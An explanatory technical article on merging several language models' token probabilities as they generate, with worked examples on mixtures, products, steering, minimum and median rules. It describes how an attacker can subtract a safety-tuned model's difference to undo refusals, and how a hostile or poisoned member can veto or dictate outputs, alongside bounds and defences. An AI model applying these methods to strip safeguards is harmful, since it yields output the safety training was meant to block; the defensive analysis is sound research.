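# Combining the outputs of several AI models as they generate: uses for safety and ways it can be attacked

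## How the predictions of several models are combined

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Someone who runs two or more models side by side can merge their lists of probabilities into one before picking each word, so that the combined system writes a single text. This does not require retraining any of the models.

Machine-learning researchers combined models in this way decades before chatbots existed, mainly to make predictions more accurate. The same arithmetic now matters for safety. Combining a large model with a small one can make it refuse harmful requests more often if the small model refuses them, or less often if the small model complies with everything. When several models of uncertain quality write a text together, the formula that combines their predictions also determines how much harm a single bad model can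 do.

### From scores to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. Logits can be positive or negative and add up to nothing in particular, so software turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

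$$p(x)=\frac{e^{\ell(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\ell(y)}}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the logit of token $x$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is called normalisation. The formula is the softmax function, and its result is the model's next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

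Suppose a user has asked for something dubious and the reply can begin with only three tokens: "Sure", "Sorry" or "Well". Model A gives these tokens the logits 4.64, 3.39 and 2.70. Their exponentials are roughly 104, 30 and 15, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A logit is therefore the token's log-probability (the natural logarithm of its probability) plus a constant that all tokens share at that step. Adding a number to only one logit does change the probabilities. Microsoft documents an option, logit_bias, that lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. Adding 1 multiplies the token's odds by e, about 2.7, and adding −100 effectively bans it.

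### The combining rules

The models being combined are called members, and the formula that turns their distributions into one is called the combining rule. Three example models will be used to compare the rules. Model A is a large model without safety training, the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Model B is a small model with this training, and it gives the three tokens probabilities of 5%, 75% and 20%. Model C is the same small model before safety training, and it gives them 60%, 30% and 10%.

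The simplest rule is the mixture, a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Sampling from a mixture is equivalent to picking one member at random, with probability equal to its weight, and sampling the token from that member alone. With equal weights, "Sure" gets 45% in the example and "Sorry" gets 42%. A token's probability in the mixture always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the members give it.

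The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, set out the main alternative. A product of experts multiplies the members' probabilities and normalises the result:

$$p_{\text{prod}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_k(x)^{w_k}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In Hinton's version, every weight is 1. He described it as having each member draw an output independently, keeping the output if they all agree, and otherwise starting again. Models A, B and C would all draw the same token in 6.8% of attempts, and in 66% of those cases the token would be "Sorry". Smaller weights make the product less extreme. If each member has a weight of one third, the product becomes a geometric mean and "Sorry" gets 47%.

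Hinton multiplied the models' predictions because a product can combine partial constraints and so be more precise than the models in it, which a mixture cannot. For example, one expert might score sentences on whether their tenses agree, and another on whether subject and verb agree in number. A sentence then needs a fair score from both to remain probable. However, any one expert can rule out an output by giving it a probability of zero. Hinton (2013) pointed this out to students in *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models* and advised them to keep overconfident experts out of a product. In a mixture, a new model can lower an output's probability only by taking weight from the other models.

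Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding log-probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding logits gives the same result, because normalisation removes the constants that separate logits from log-probabilities. One can also subtract the log-probabilities of an untuned model from those of its tuned version, multiply the difference by a number α, and add the result to the log-probabilities of a third model. The difference between the tuned and untuned models is called the steering difference, and α is the steering strength.

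Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, used this rule to make a large model behave as though it had not learned certain facts, such as the outcomes of past company takeovers that would spoil a test of its forecasts. In their notation $P$ is the large model, $q$ a small model tuned on material to keep and $p$ a small model tuned on material to forget:

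$$\hat\ell(x)=\ell_P(x)+\alpha\,\bigl(\ell_q(x)-\ell_p(x)\bigr)$$

Replacing each logit by a log-probability plus a constant, and then taking exponentials on both sides, gives the form of a product:

$$\hat p(x)\;\propto\;P(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The sign ∝ means "equal after normalisation". If the two small models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the large model's score for that token does not change. The score increases if the tuned small model gives the token a higher probability than the untuned one does, and decreases if it gives a lower one.

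In the example, safety training cut the small model's probability of "Sure" from 60% to 5%, one twelfth of its earlier value. It multiplied the probability of "Sorry" by 2.5 and that of "Well" by 2. In logits, these changes are −2.48, +0.92 and +0.69. Adding them to A's logits gives 2.16, 4.31 and 3.39, which the softmax converts to 8%, 66% and 26%. The large model, which was not trained to refuse, now usually begins with a refusal.

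Two further rules look at each token separately and keep one member's number. The pointwise minimum gives every token the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, and the pointwise median gives it the middle one. Both need normalising afterwards:

$$p_{\min}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\min_k p_k(x)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{med}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\operatorname*{median}_k\,p_k(x)$$

| Probability in % | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" |
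|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: large, no safety training | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Model B: small, with safety training | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Model C: small, before safety training | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 45.0 | 41.7 | 13.3 |
| Product, weights of 1/3 | 36.4 | 47.0 | 16.6 |
| Product, weights of 1 | 30.9 | 66.2 | 2.9 |
| A plus steering difference B − C, α = 0.5 | 30.6 | 47.9 | 21.4 |
| A plus steering difference B − C, α = 1 | 7.7 | 65.9 | 26.4 |
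| A plus steering difference B − C, α = 2 | 0.3 | 75.5 | 24.2 |
| Pointwise minimum | 14.3 | 57.1 | 28.6 |
| Pointwise median | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

Two of the three models favour "Sure", and the mixture and the median both rank it first. In this example the median equals model C's prediction exactly, and B's very different probabilities are never the middle value. The product and the minimum rank "Sorry" first because B gives "Sure" only 5%.

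Taking the minimum raises "Well" to 28.6%, although no member gives it more than 20%, because the other two tokens lost more probability than it did before normalisation. Steering has a similar effect when it lowers the probability of disputed tokens. This raises the probability of the remaining tokens, which may include one that no member rated highly.

Before normalisation, the three minima add up to 0.35. This sum is the members' overlap, the probability mass that they all share. If it were zero, the minima could not be normalised into a distribution. The median can fail in the same way, for instance when three members are each certain of a different token. A system can abstain, meaning it returns no output, when the overlap is very low.

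### Consensus and coverage

Most of these rules belong to one family. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it as a generalised mean with a single adjustable number, τ:

$$p_\tau(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)^{\tau}\Bigr)^{1/\tau}$$

The power mean with exponent τ equals the mixture at τ = 1. It approaches the product with weights that add up to 1 as τ approaches 0, the minimum as τ goes to minus infinity, and the maximum as τ goes to plus infinity. The maximum gives each token the highest probability that any member assigns to it. The median is not part of this family.

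When τ is 0 or less, the combination gives an output zero probability if any member does. Chan and colleagues call this consensus-seeking. When τ is above 0, an output keeps some probability as long as at least one member allows it, which they call coverage-seeking. Real models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the difference is one of degree. The further τ is below zero, the more the lowest of the members' probabilities counts.

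Each rule in the family is also the best possible compromise between its members, under some definition of distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable an output is under P than under Q, taken over outputs drawn from P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric. It is infinite if P gives some probability to an output that Q rules out, but an output that only P rules out does not make it infinite. This asymmetry accounts for nearly all the difference between a product and a mixture of the models' distributions $p_k$. The product is the distribution P that minimises the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_k)$, so it gives no probability to an output that any model rules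 out. The mixture minimises the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,P)$, so it gives some probability to every output that at least one model allows.

Taking the minimum keeps the largest ratio between an output's combined probability and its probability in any member as small as possible. In the example that ratio is 1/0.35, so no token is more than 2.9 times as probable in the combination as it is in the member that gives it the lowest probability. This worst-case guarantee is attractive for safety, but it weakens as the members' distributions overlap less.

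The idea of deriving a rule from a sum of divergences came to language models with Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. They wanted to write formulas such as "child-like model minus 0.6 times adult-sounding model" and have them mean something precise. Their theorem says that the distribution with the smallest value of $\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_i)$ at a given token is

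$$P(x)=\text{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\sum_i\lambda_i\log Q_i(x)\Bigr)$$

under mild technical conditions. The weights $\lambda_i$ may be negative, and a negative weight rewards distance from that model instead of closeness. The steering rule fits the formula exactly. Its weights are 1 for the large model, α for the tuned small one and −α for the untuned one, which add up to 1, so the division has no effect. Steering thus looks for a distribution that is close to the large model and the tuned model and far from the untuned one. Several earlier methods for controlling the style or toxicity of generated text turn out to be special cases of the same sum.

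When models are combined by summing log-probabilities, a token that one model gives a tiny probability can become likely only if another model has a very large weight. Dekoninck and colleagues addressed this with a "union" operator, which scores each token by the higher of the probabilities that two models give it. In their demonstration, the union made a chatbot sound like both a human and an alien, whereas the plain sum had leaned toward the human.

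Chan and colleagues compared the minimum, product, mixture and maximum on five kinds of task, including school mathematics and database queries, mostly with two members at a time. They applied the formulas to whole texts, which is harder than applying them token by token and gives different results. The consensus-seeking rules did better, and the minimum did best overall. The mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can never exceed that of the best member. For the same reason, a mixture of whole texts produces harmful text exactly as often as its members do on average. However, all the members in these experiments were ordinary, competent models, and a rule that works well for two honest members may be a poor choice when one is dishonest.

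### What a combination requires

Combining models token by token requires access to each model's next-token distribution at every step and the ability to have each model continue a text that the others partly wrote. Anyone who has a model's weights, its learned numbers, has both. Customers who use a model through a company's API mostly do not, and in 2026 the access they get varies by company and by model.

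OpenAI's technical reference page *Create a model response* still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, with top alternatives for each token. But GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models when it was released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities or custom sampling settings, according to the company's *Changelog*. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, mentions neither. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested the previous generation, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reported that they could get the log-probability of the chosen token, but that requests for several alternatives often ended in a server error. Their examples had the models' reasoning switched off.

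Anthropic's compatibility layer lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities or a logit bias, and that the log-probabilities field in the reply is always empty. Google gives developers more access. Sample code in its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for users of its Vertex AI cloud service, prints the chosen token and its leading alternatives at each step. LangChain, a software library for building on such models, lists the permitted number of alternatives as 1 to 20. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's forum, one developer complained that a newer Google interface omits the log-probabilities setting.

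Even a list of twenty alternatives covers only a small part of a model's vocabulary. The customer knows only that a missing token's probability is no higher than that of the last token shown. This affects a mixture fairly little, because the missing probabilities are small and would add little. But a product or a steering difference depends on ratios, and the ratio of two small unknown probabilities could be very large or very small. Exact combination is therefore mostly limited to people who use downloadable models and companies that combine their own models.

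The members also have to use the same tokens. If "Sorry" is one token for one model and two for another, their probabilities can't be combined token by token. In one test, Merchant and Levy avoided this problem by choosing a small model with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as the large ones. Others have merged two vocabularies into one list or mapped the tokens of both into a shared numerical space. Chan and colleagues combine the models one byte at a time. Bytes are the units in which computers store characters. To get the byte probabilities, they add up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the same string, using an approximation in practice. Model A above would give "S" a 90% probability of being the first byte, since "Sure" and "Sorry" both begin with it.

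The steering difference may not be meaningful even when the models share a vocabulary. Merchant and Levy warn that their method is sensitive to layout. If the large model is about to write a company's name after a list number and the small models predict a ticker symbol there, the steering difference at that step may be mostly noise. The added computation is more manageable. By their count, two small helpers with $n$ parameters each raise the work per token from $2N$ to $2(N+2n)$ operations for a large model with $N$ parameters. That is about 30% more for the models in their finance experiments, which have 27 billion and 4 billion parameters.

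### Who the attacker is

Attacks on combined models fall into two settings, and a defence that works in one may be useless in the other.

In one setting, the attacker is the one combining the models, adding others to a safety-trained model, usually a downloadable one, to get harmful output. The attacker chooses the members, the rule and the steering strength, so a robust combining rule offers no protection, because the attacker won't use it. The same formula also works for the attack. In the example, setting α = −1 subtracts the effect of safety training instead of adding it, which raises the probability of "Sure" to 98.5%. Developers can still decide which weights and probabilities to release, and they can try to train models that better resist these attacks.

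In the other setting, the person who combines the models is honest, but one model is hostile, meaning that somebody built or altered it to push the combined output towards harm or error. The attacker controls only that model's distribution at each step. The choice of rule is itself a defence, because some rules limit the attacker's influence much more than others. If model C is replaced with a hostile model that gives "Sure" 100% and every other token 0%, the probability of "Sure" rises from 45% to 58% in the equal-weight mixture and from 60% to 70% in the median. In the product and the minimum it rises to 100%, because under those rules any token that one model gives 0% also gets 0% in the combined output.

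## How far one member can move the combined result

When a hostile model replaced model C, it shifted the combined result only moderately under the mixture and the median, but completely determined it under the product and the minimum. The effects differ because each rule gives a single member different powers. Some rules let a member add, which means raising the probability of an output that the others give a low probability. Some let it veto, which means removing an output that the others give a high probability. A member dictates if it can determine the result whatever the others predict.

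A veto is useful when the only safe member holds it and dangerous when a hostile one does. The formulas treat both cases alike.

### Mixtures

Let $h$ be the distribution of one member with weight $w$, and let $r$ be the weighted average of all the others, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. The mixture is then

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-w)\,r(x)+w\,h(x)$$

Since $h(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between $(1-w)\,r(x)$ and $(1-w)\,r(x)+w$. If the other members give a token a probability of 0%, a member with a weight of 0.05 can raise it to at most 5%. If the others give a token 80% and this member gives it 0%, the combined probability is still 76%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage of averaging, because one member cannot block an undesirable output, even by giving it a probability of 0%.

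The limit of $w$ holds for one token, and a reply has hundreds. Suppose the hostile member pushes at every step for a token that no other member would choose. The chance that at least one such token gets into a text of $T$ tokens is

$$1-(1-w)^T$$

With $w=0.05$, the probability that at least one token comes from the hostile member passes 50% after 14 tokens and reaches 99.4% after 100. On average, the hostile member supplies five of those 100 tokens.

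The harm one token does depends on how the other members continue the text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that changing one token changes the distribution of every later one, and that some attacks on safety training work by turning an opening "Sorry" into "Sure". An attacker who needs ten particular tokens in a row, none of which any other member would write, has only a $0.05^{10}$ chance of getting them at any given point, or about one in ten trillion. Most attacks will fall between these cases, since honest members may continue a sentence that the hostile one began.

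Drawing one member at the start and letting it write the whole answer keeps the limit at $w$, however long the answer is. The hostile member then writes 5% of answers in full and contributes nothing to the rest.

Many systems always take the most probable token instead of sampling at random. A hostile member can then change the token only if the leading token's lead is small enough to overcome. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to protect systems that look up documents before answering. The members are copies of one model, each reading different retrieved passages, some of them planted by the attacker. The system adds up the members' probabilities for each token. No probability exceeds 1, so $k$ corrupted members can raise a rival token's total by at most $k$. If the honest members' top token leads by more than that, no planted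 text can overturn it. For long answers, the system also requires a minimum lead. Below that, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents, which the attacker cannot influence.

Ghitu and Wicker let each member cast a single vote, which amounts to a mixture of members that are all certain. They train every member on a separate slice of the data, so that one poisoned training example can corrupt only one member. A token with $V_1$ votes is safe from $k$ corrupted members if the runner-up's total $V_2$ satisfies

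$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

The factor of 2 appears because a corrupted member might otherwise have voted for the winner, so its switch can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up. Xiang and colleagues do not need the factor because they measure the lead among honest members only.

With 20 members, protecting against nine corrupted ones requires a lead of 19, which only a unanimous vote provides. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests of plain voting on three small language models, the guaranteed opening stretch of text averaged about six tokens for $k=1$ and half a token or less for $k=9$. These figures assume the worst possible attacker. A real poisoning attack on a tenth of the training data, far more than the guarantees cover, succeeded less than 6% of the time against the voting members.

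### Products

A product turns a disagreement between members into a sum of log-odds. For any two tokens $x$ and $y$,

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{prod}}(x)}{p_{\text{prod}}(y)}=\sum_k w_k\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(y)}$$

When the weights add up to 1, the rule averages the members' log-odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls perhaps the most natural way to see it. In one of its examples, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. A plain average gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The product gives 75%, 15% and 10%, so the 5% forecast pulls the middle outcome down further than it does in the average.

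When models are combined by a weighted sum of their log-odds, any member with a weight above zero can veto a token. Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no limit in either direction. As a member's probability for a token approaches zero, its term in the sum goes to minus infinity, and no finite support from the other members can offset it.

A hostile member can also force the output it favours using only vetoes. If it vetoes every alternative, normalisation gives all the probability to that output, provided the other members gave it some probability.

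Honest members can do similar damage by being overconfident. Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, combined 512 small statistical models, each trained on 256 examples, to predict apartment prices in the UK. They used a score that penalizes confident errors, where lower is better. In one version of the experiment, the plain product scored 244, a mixture scored −0.18, and a product whose weights varied from case to case scored −0.19. This last method reduced a model's weight towards zero wherever its training data provided little information about the case. That works well for honest members that lack information, but it would not stop a hostile member, which can report high confidence everywhere.

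Small weights help more, up to a point. Suppose the other members together favour "Sorry" over "Sure" by 9 to 1, and all weights add up to 1. A hostile member with weight $w$ reverses that preference only if its own odds in favour of "Sure" exceed

$$9^{(1-w)/w}$$

A member with a weight of one half needs odds of more than 9 to 1 to outweigh the others. With a weight of one third it needs more than 81 to 1, and with 0.05 it needs more than $10^{18}$ to 1. Ordinary models seldom produce odds as high as that last figure. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) measured a small model's logits on medical text and found that about 95% of them fell between roughly −8 and 8. The odds between two tokens at opposite ends of that range are about nine million to 1.

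An attacker who controls a member's output can report any number, including a logit of minus one billion, so whoever combines the models has to provide the protection. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) limits each member's log-probabilities to a range from −γ to 0 before adding them. Every member is the same model reading one confidential example, such as an email, and the limit is meant to keep any single email from leaving a visible trace in the answer. It also works against hostile members. With all weights at 1, one member can shift the log-odds between two tokens by at most γ. If γ is 5, a member that totally rejects a token divides its odds by at most about 148. Two other members that each favour the token by 20 to 1 outweigh this, because together they multiply its odds by 400.

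A common sampling shortcut can bring back the absolute veto. Many programs keep only the most probable tokens, perhaps the top 100, and set the probability of all the others to zero. If the software cuts each member's list before multiplying, even an honest member vetoes every token outside its own list. Vinod and colleagues avoid this by taking the list from a reference model that has seen none of the confidential documents and widening it slightly, by only about ten tokens in their experiments.

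### Steering differences

Steering also adds log-odds, but it uses the difference between two members. Let the large model prefer X to Y by a margin $m$, measured in log-odds, and let tuning move the small model's log-odds by $d$ towards Y. The combined log-odds in favour of X are

$$m-\alpha d$$

The choice flips when $\alpha d$ is greater than $m$.

Suppose the large model gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. Before tuning, the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, or 4 to 1. After tuning, it gives them 0.2 and 0.8, or 1 to 4, so tuning has divided its odds by 16. At α = 1, the combined odds are 9 to 16, and the probability of X falls from 0.9 to 0.36. At α = 0.5, the steering divides the large model's odds by 4, the square root of 16, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 and X remains more likely, with a probability of 0.69. The two options are equally likely at α ≈ 0.79.

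The formula contains no term for a model's size or competence, so the result would be the same even if the large model in the example had a thousand times as many parameters as the small one. In an extreme case, Merchant and Levy also steered a large model with a pair of trigram models, which are simple tables of which token tends to follow the previous two. On a benchmark for removing unwanted knowledge, both the trigram pair and a pair of real language models matched or improved on earlier methods.

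The large model's only protection is its margin between tokens. If its odds for X had been 99 to 1, the same small pair at α = 1 would have left X at 86%. When the large model gives the competing tokens nearly equal probability, a slight change in the small model decides the outcome. Greater competence therefore helps only if it also makes the large model more confident at the tokens that matter.

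Either small model can do harm if it is hostile. The tuned one can promote a token by giving it a high probability, and the untuned one can do so by giving it a very low probability, because the formula divides by that number. If the untuned model in the example gave X a probability of one in a million instead of 0.8, the score for X would rise by a factor of 800,000 at α = 1. Merchant and Levy also tested a variant that blocks a fixed number of tokens at each step, choosing those that the difference between the small models penalizes most. A blocked token cannot be generated, however high a probability the large model gives it.

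Limiting the difference itself restores a bound. Vinod and colleagues start from the logits $\ell_0$ of a reference model and add the average difference of $B$ members, after cutting every difference to the range from $-C$ to $C$:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\ell_0(x)+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C\bigl(\ell_i(x)-\ell_0(x)\bigr)$$

One member can move any logit by at most $C/B$. With $C=1$ and $B=8$ members, the limit is 0.125, so one member can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.28. The limit reduces quality only slightly, because the differences have about a tenth of the spread of the logits, and $C=1$ left more than 95% of them unchanged. Clipping the raw logits to the same range made the distribution almost uniform, which produces gibberish.

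This bound also loosens as the text grows. At a standard sampling temperature of 1, the KL divergence between texts of $T$ tokens written with and without a given member's contribution is at most $TC^2/(2B^2)$. With the same $C$ and $B$, the bound is 0.78 after 100 tokens and twice that after 200. Doubling the number of members divides it by four.

### The minimum, the median and the maximum

Under the minimum, a member can lower a token's score but cannot raise it above the lowest value among the others. Before normalisation it can therefore only remove. Normalisation then divides every score by the overlap, here written Δ, and this is the one way in which a member can add. For every member $j$,

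$$p_{\min}(x)=\frac{\min_k p_k(x)}{\Delta}\le\frac{p_j(x)}{\Delta}$$

If the safest member gives harmful outputs 1% in total and the overlap is 0.5, the combination gives them at most 2%.

The hostile member helps set the overlap. When it gave "Sure" 100% and everything else 0%, the only shared probability was model B's 5% for "Sure". Dividing by the overlap of 0.05 turned that 5% into 100%. So with the minimum, as with the product, one member can determine the result by giving every alternative 0%.

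Abstention prevents this attack. If the system returns nothing whenever the overlap is below 0.2, the probability of "Sure" can't exceed 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%, and a hostile member that lowers the overlap further only makes the system abstain. The sampler in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) limits each member's influence by design, but the paper notes that an adversary can always force abstention when the guarantee relies on a single safe member. The factor 1/Δ also compounds when the rule is applied token by token. With an overlap of 0.9 at every step, the bound after 100 tokens is a factor of about 38,000, which rules out very little.

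If most members are honest, using the median takes away the hostile member's control over the guarantee, because the middle value always lies between the lowest and highest honest probabilities. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on how often the median produces unsafe outputs. The limit is the sum of the probabilities that the honest members give to those outputs, divided by the overlap among the honest members alone. If two honest members out of three each give unsafe outputs 1% and overlap by 0.8, the median gives those outputs at most 2.5%, whatever the third member does. The bound becomes weaker as the honest members' overlap shrinks. Models A and B gave "Sure" 70% and 5% and overlapped by just 0.35, so the bound exceeds 100% and the hostile member could set the median to almost any value between 5% and 70%.

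With the maximum, a member can add a token but cannot veto one, which is the reverse of the minimum. If one member of a group of $K$ gives a token 100%, that token's combined probability is at least $1/K$. If all the other members agree exactly with each other, it is at least one half, however many of them there are.

The table sets out these powers for a member with weight $w$, assuming that the other members are honest.

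| Rule | Can one member add? | Can it veto? | Can it dictate? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, random sampling | Yes, by up to $w$ per token | No | No | Its weight, though the risk accumulates over a text |
| Mixture, most probable token | Only if the leading token is barely ahead | Only if the leading token is barely ahead | Only where the lead is small | The other members' lead |
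| Product | Yes, by vetoing the alternatives | Yes | Yes | Its weight, once its log-probabilities have a floor |
| Steering difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | α, the large model's margin and any cap on the difference |
| Minimum | Only through normalisation, by a factor of up to 1/Δ | Yes | Yes, unless the system abstains at low overlap | The overlap of all members |
| Median | Up to the highest honest value, before normalisation | Down to the lowest honest value, before normalisation | No, if the honest majority overlaps well | The overlap of the honest members |
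| Maximum | Yes, to at least $1/K$ | No | No, unless the others give the alternatives almost nothing | The probability that the others give to alternatives |

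## Combining at each token and combining whole texts

A combining rule can act on each next token or on complete texts. To combine complete texts, the software combines the probabilities that the models give to each entire reply, then normalises once over all possible replies. Most systems combine token by token because there are far too many possible replies to list. But many arguments for combining models concern complete texts, and the two procedures can give very different results.

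### A physicist who is also an author

Chan and colleagues demonstrated the difference with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two next-token distributions, so the two members were the same model reading different prompts. A good combination should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

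The team used the token-by-token product to search for 200 likely completions, each ending in a full stop, and scored each one in two ways. The token-by-token score normalises the product at each token and multiplies the results along the text. The whole-text score multiplies the full completion's probabilities under the two prompts and normalises once across all 200 completions. For comparison, the team also measured each completion's probability after an explicit joint prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is".

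The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the joint prompt, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Compared with the whole-text scores, the token-by-token scores gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", an astronomer who wrote popular books.

Chan and colleagues trace this to the opening words. "A" and "my" are likely after either prompt, while any particular name is fairly unlikely. The token-by-token rule therefore tends to start with "a", regardless of whether the two prompts will agree on what comes next. The result comes from one pair of prompts on an old model, and the 200 completions were only those the token-by-token search had found. But the cause is arithmetic and applies to models of any size.

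### What normalising at each step leaves out

An invented two-step example shows the effect, with each phrase counted as one token. Suppose both prompts give "a" a probability of 75% and "Carl" 25%. After "Carl", both give "Sagan" 100%. After "a", the physicist prompt gives "brilliant physicist" 90% and "great guy" 10%, and the author prompt gives "brilliant novelist" 90% and "great guy" 10%.

At the first step, the product is 0.5625 for "a" and 0.0625 for "Carl", or 90% and 10% after normalising. After "a", the only phrase that both prompts allow is "great guy", so normalising raises its product from 0.01 to 100%. Multiplying token by token therefore produces "a great guy" 90% of the time. Multiplying whole texts gives 0.075 × 0.075 for "a great guy" and 0.25 × 0.25 for "Carl Sagan", which makes "Carl Sagan" about eleven times as likely.

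| Probability in % | "a great guy" | "Carl Sagan" |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt alone | 7.5 | 25.0 |
| Product, token by token | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Product, whole texts | 8.3 | 91.7 |
| Minimum, token by token | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| Minimum, whole texts | 23.1 | 76.9 |

Let $Z_t$ be the number by which the rule divides at step $t$. For the product, the two procedures are related by

$$p_{\text{whole}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{token}}(x)\,\prod_t Z_t$$

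$Z_t$ is small when the members' predictions for the next token disagree. In the example it is 0.01 after "a" and 1 after "Carl". Dividing by $Z_t$ at every step removes the penalty that a text should receive for reaching a point where the predictions disagree.

A mixture needs no normalising, but mixing at each token also gives different results from mixing whole texts. In a mixture of whole texts, a model loses weight as the text grows if it gave the earlier tokens a low probability. Mixing token by token keeps the weights fixed, so one model can begin a sentence and another can finish it, producing a sentence that neither would have written alone.

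Even a simple filter on a single model can distort the result. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) considers a model that writes three random binary digits, and a filter that allows only strings with exactly one 1. The three valid strings should be equally likely. But if the filter blocks invalid digits one at a time, 100 has a probability of one half, while 001 and 010 have a quarter each. This is because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though two of the valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1.

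The same thing happens when a model is multiplied by itself, which some researchers do to make its answers more reliable. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains why. The probability of a next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that could follow it. The token-by-token rule adds these probabilities and then raises the sum to a power, while the whole-text rule raises each text's probability to the power and then adds the results. The token-by-token rule therefore favours tokens with many unlikely continuations over tokens with a few likely ones. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), squaring a model's probabilities token by token gives answers that start with a poor token a total probability of 31%, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives them 21%.

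The gap can widen as texts get longer. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the common practice of keeping only the most probable tokens. They proved that for some models the KL divergence between the two procedures grows at least in proportion to the maximum text length.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can compute the whole-text combination exactly, but software can approximate it by writing several drafts at once and keeping track of the missing factors. Chan and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, an established statistical method. For a product, it works as follows:

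1. Start a number of empty drafts with equal weights. The main experiments used ten.
2. Extend each draft by one token, drawn from the token-by-token combination.
3. Multiply each draft's weight by $Z_t$, the number by which the token-by-token rule has just divided.
4. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then make all weights equal again. This copies promising drafts and drops poor ones.
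5. When every draft has ended, choose one with a probability proportional to its weight.

With ten drafts in the example above, nine would typically read "a great guy" and one "Carl Sagan". The second token multiplies the weight of each "a great guy" draft by 0.01 and leaves the weight of the "Carl Sagan" draft unchanged, so "Carl Sagan" holds 92% of the total weight, as it should.

The approximation fails when no draft starts with the right word. With ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that none begins with "Carl", and the method then always returns "a great guy". Overall, it returns "a great guy" 90% of the time with one draft, 39% with ten, and about 9% with a hundred. The exact combination returns it 8.3% of the time.

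The extra drafts take time. On a task requiring structured data, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took 0.33 seconds per answer on its own. Combining two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds, ten drafts took 4.62 and 75 drafts took 19.54. With byte-by-byte processing, which models with different tokenizers require, ten drafts took between 76 and 155 seconds.

Chan and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly by combining two prompts for the same model. These are some of their results with ten drafts:

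| Correct answers in % | Word sorting, Llama | School maths, Phi-4 | School maths, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
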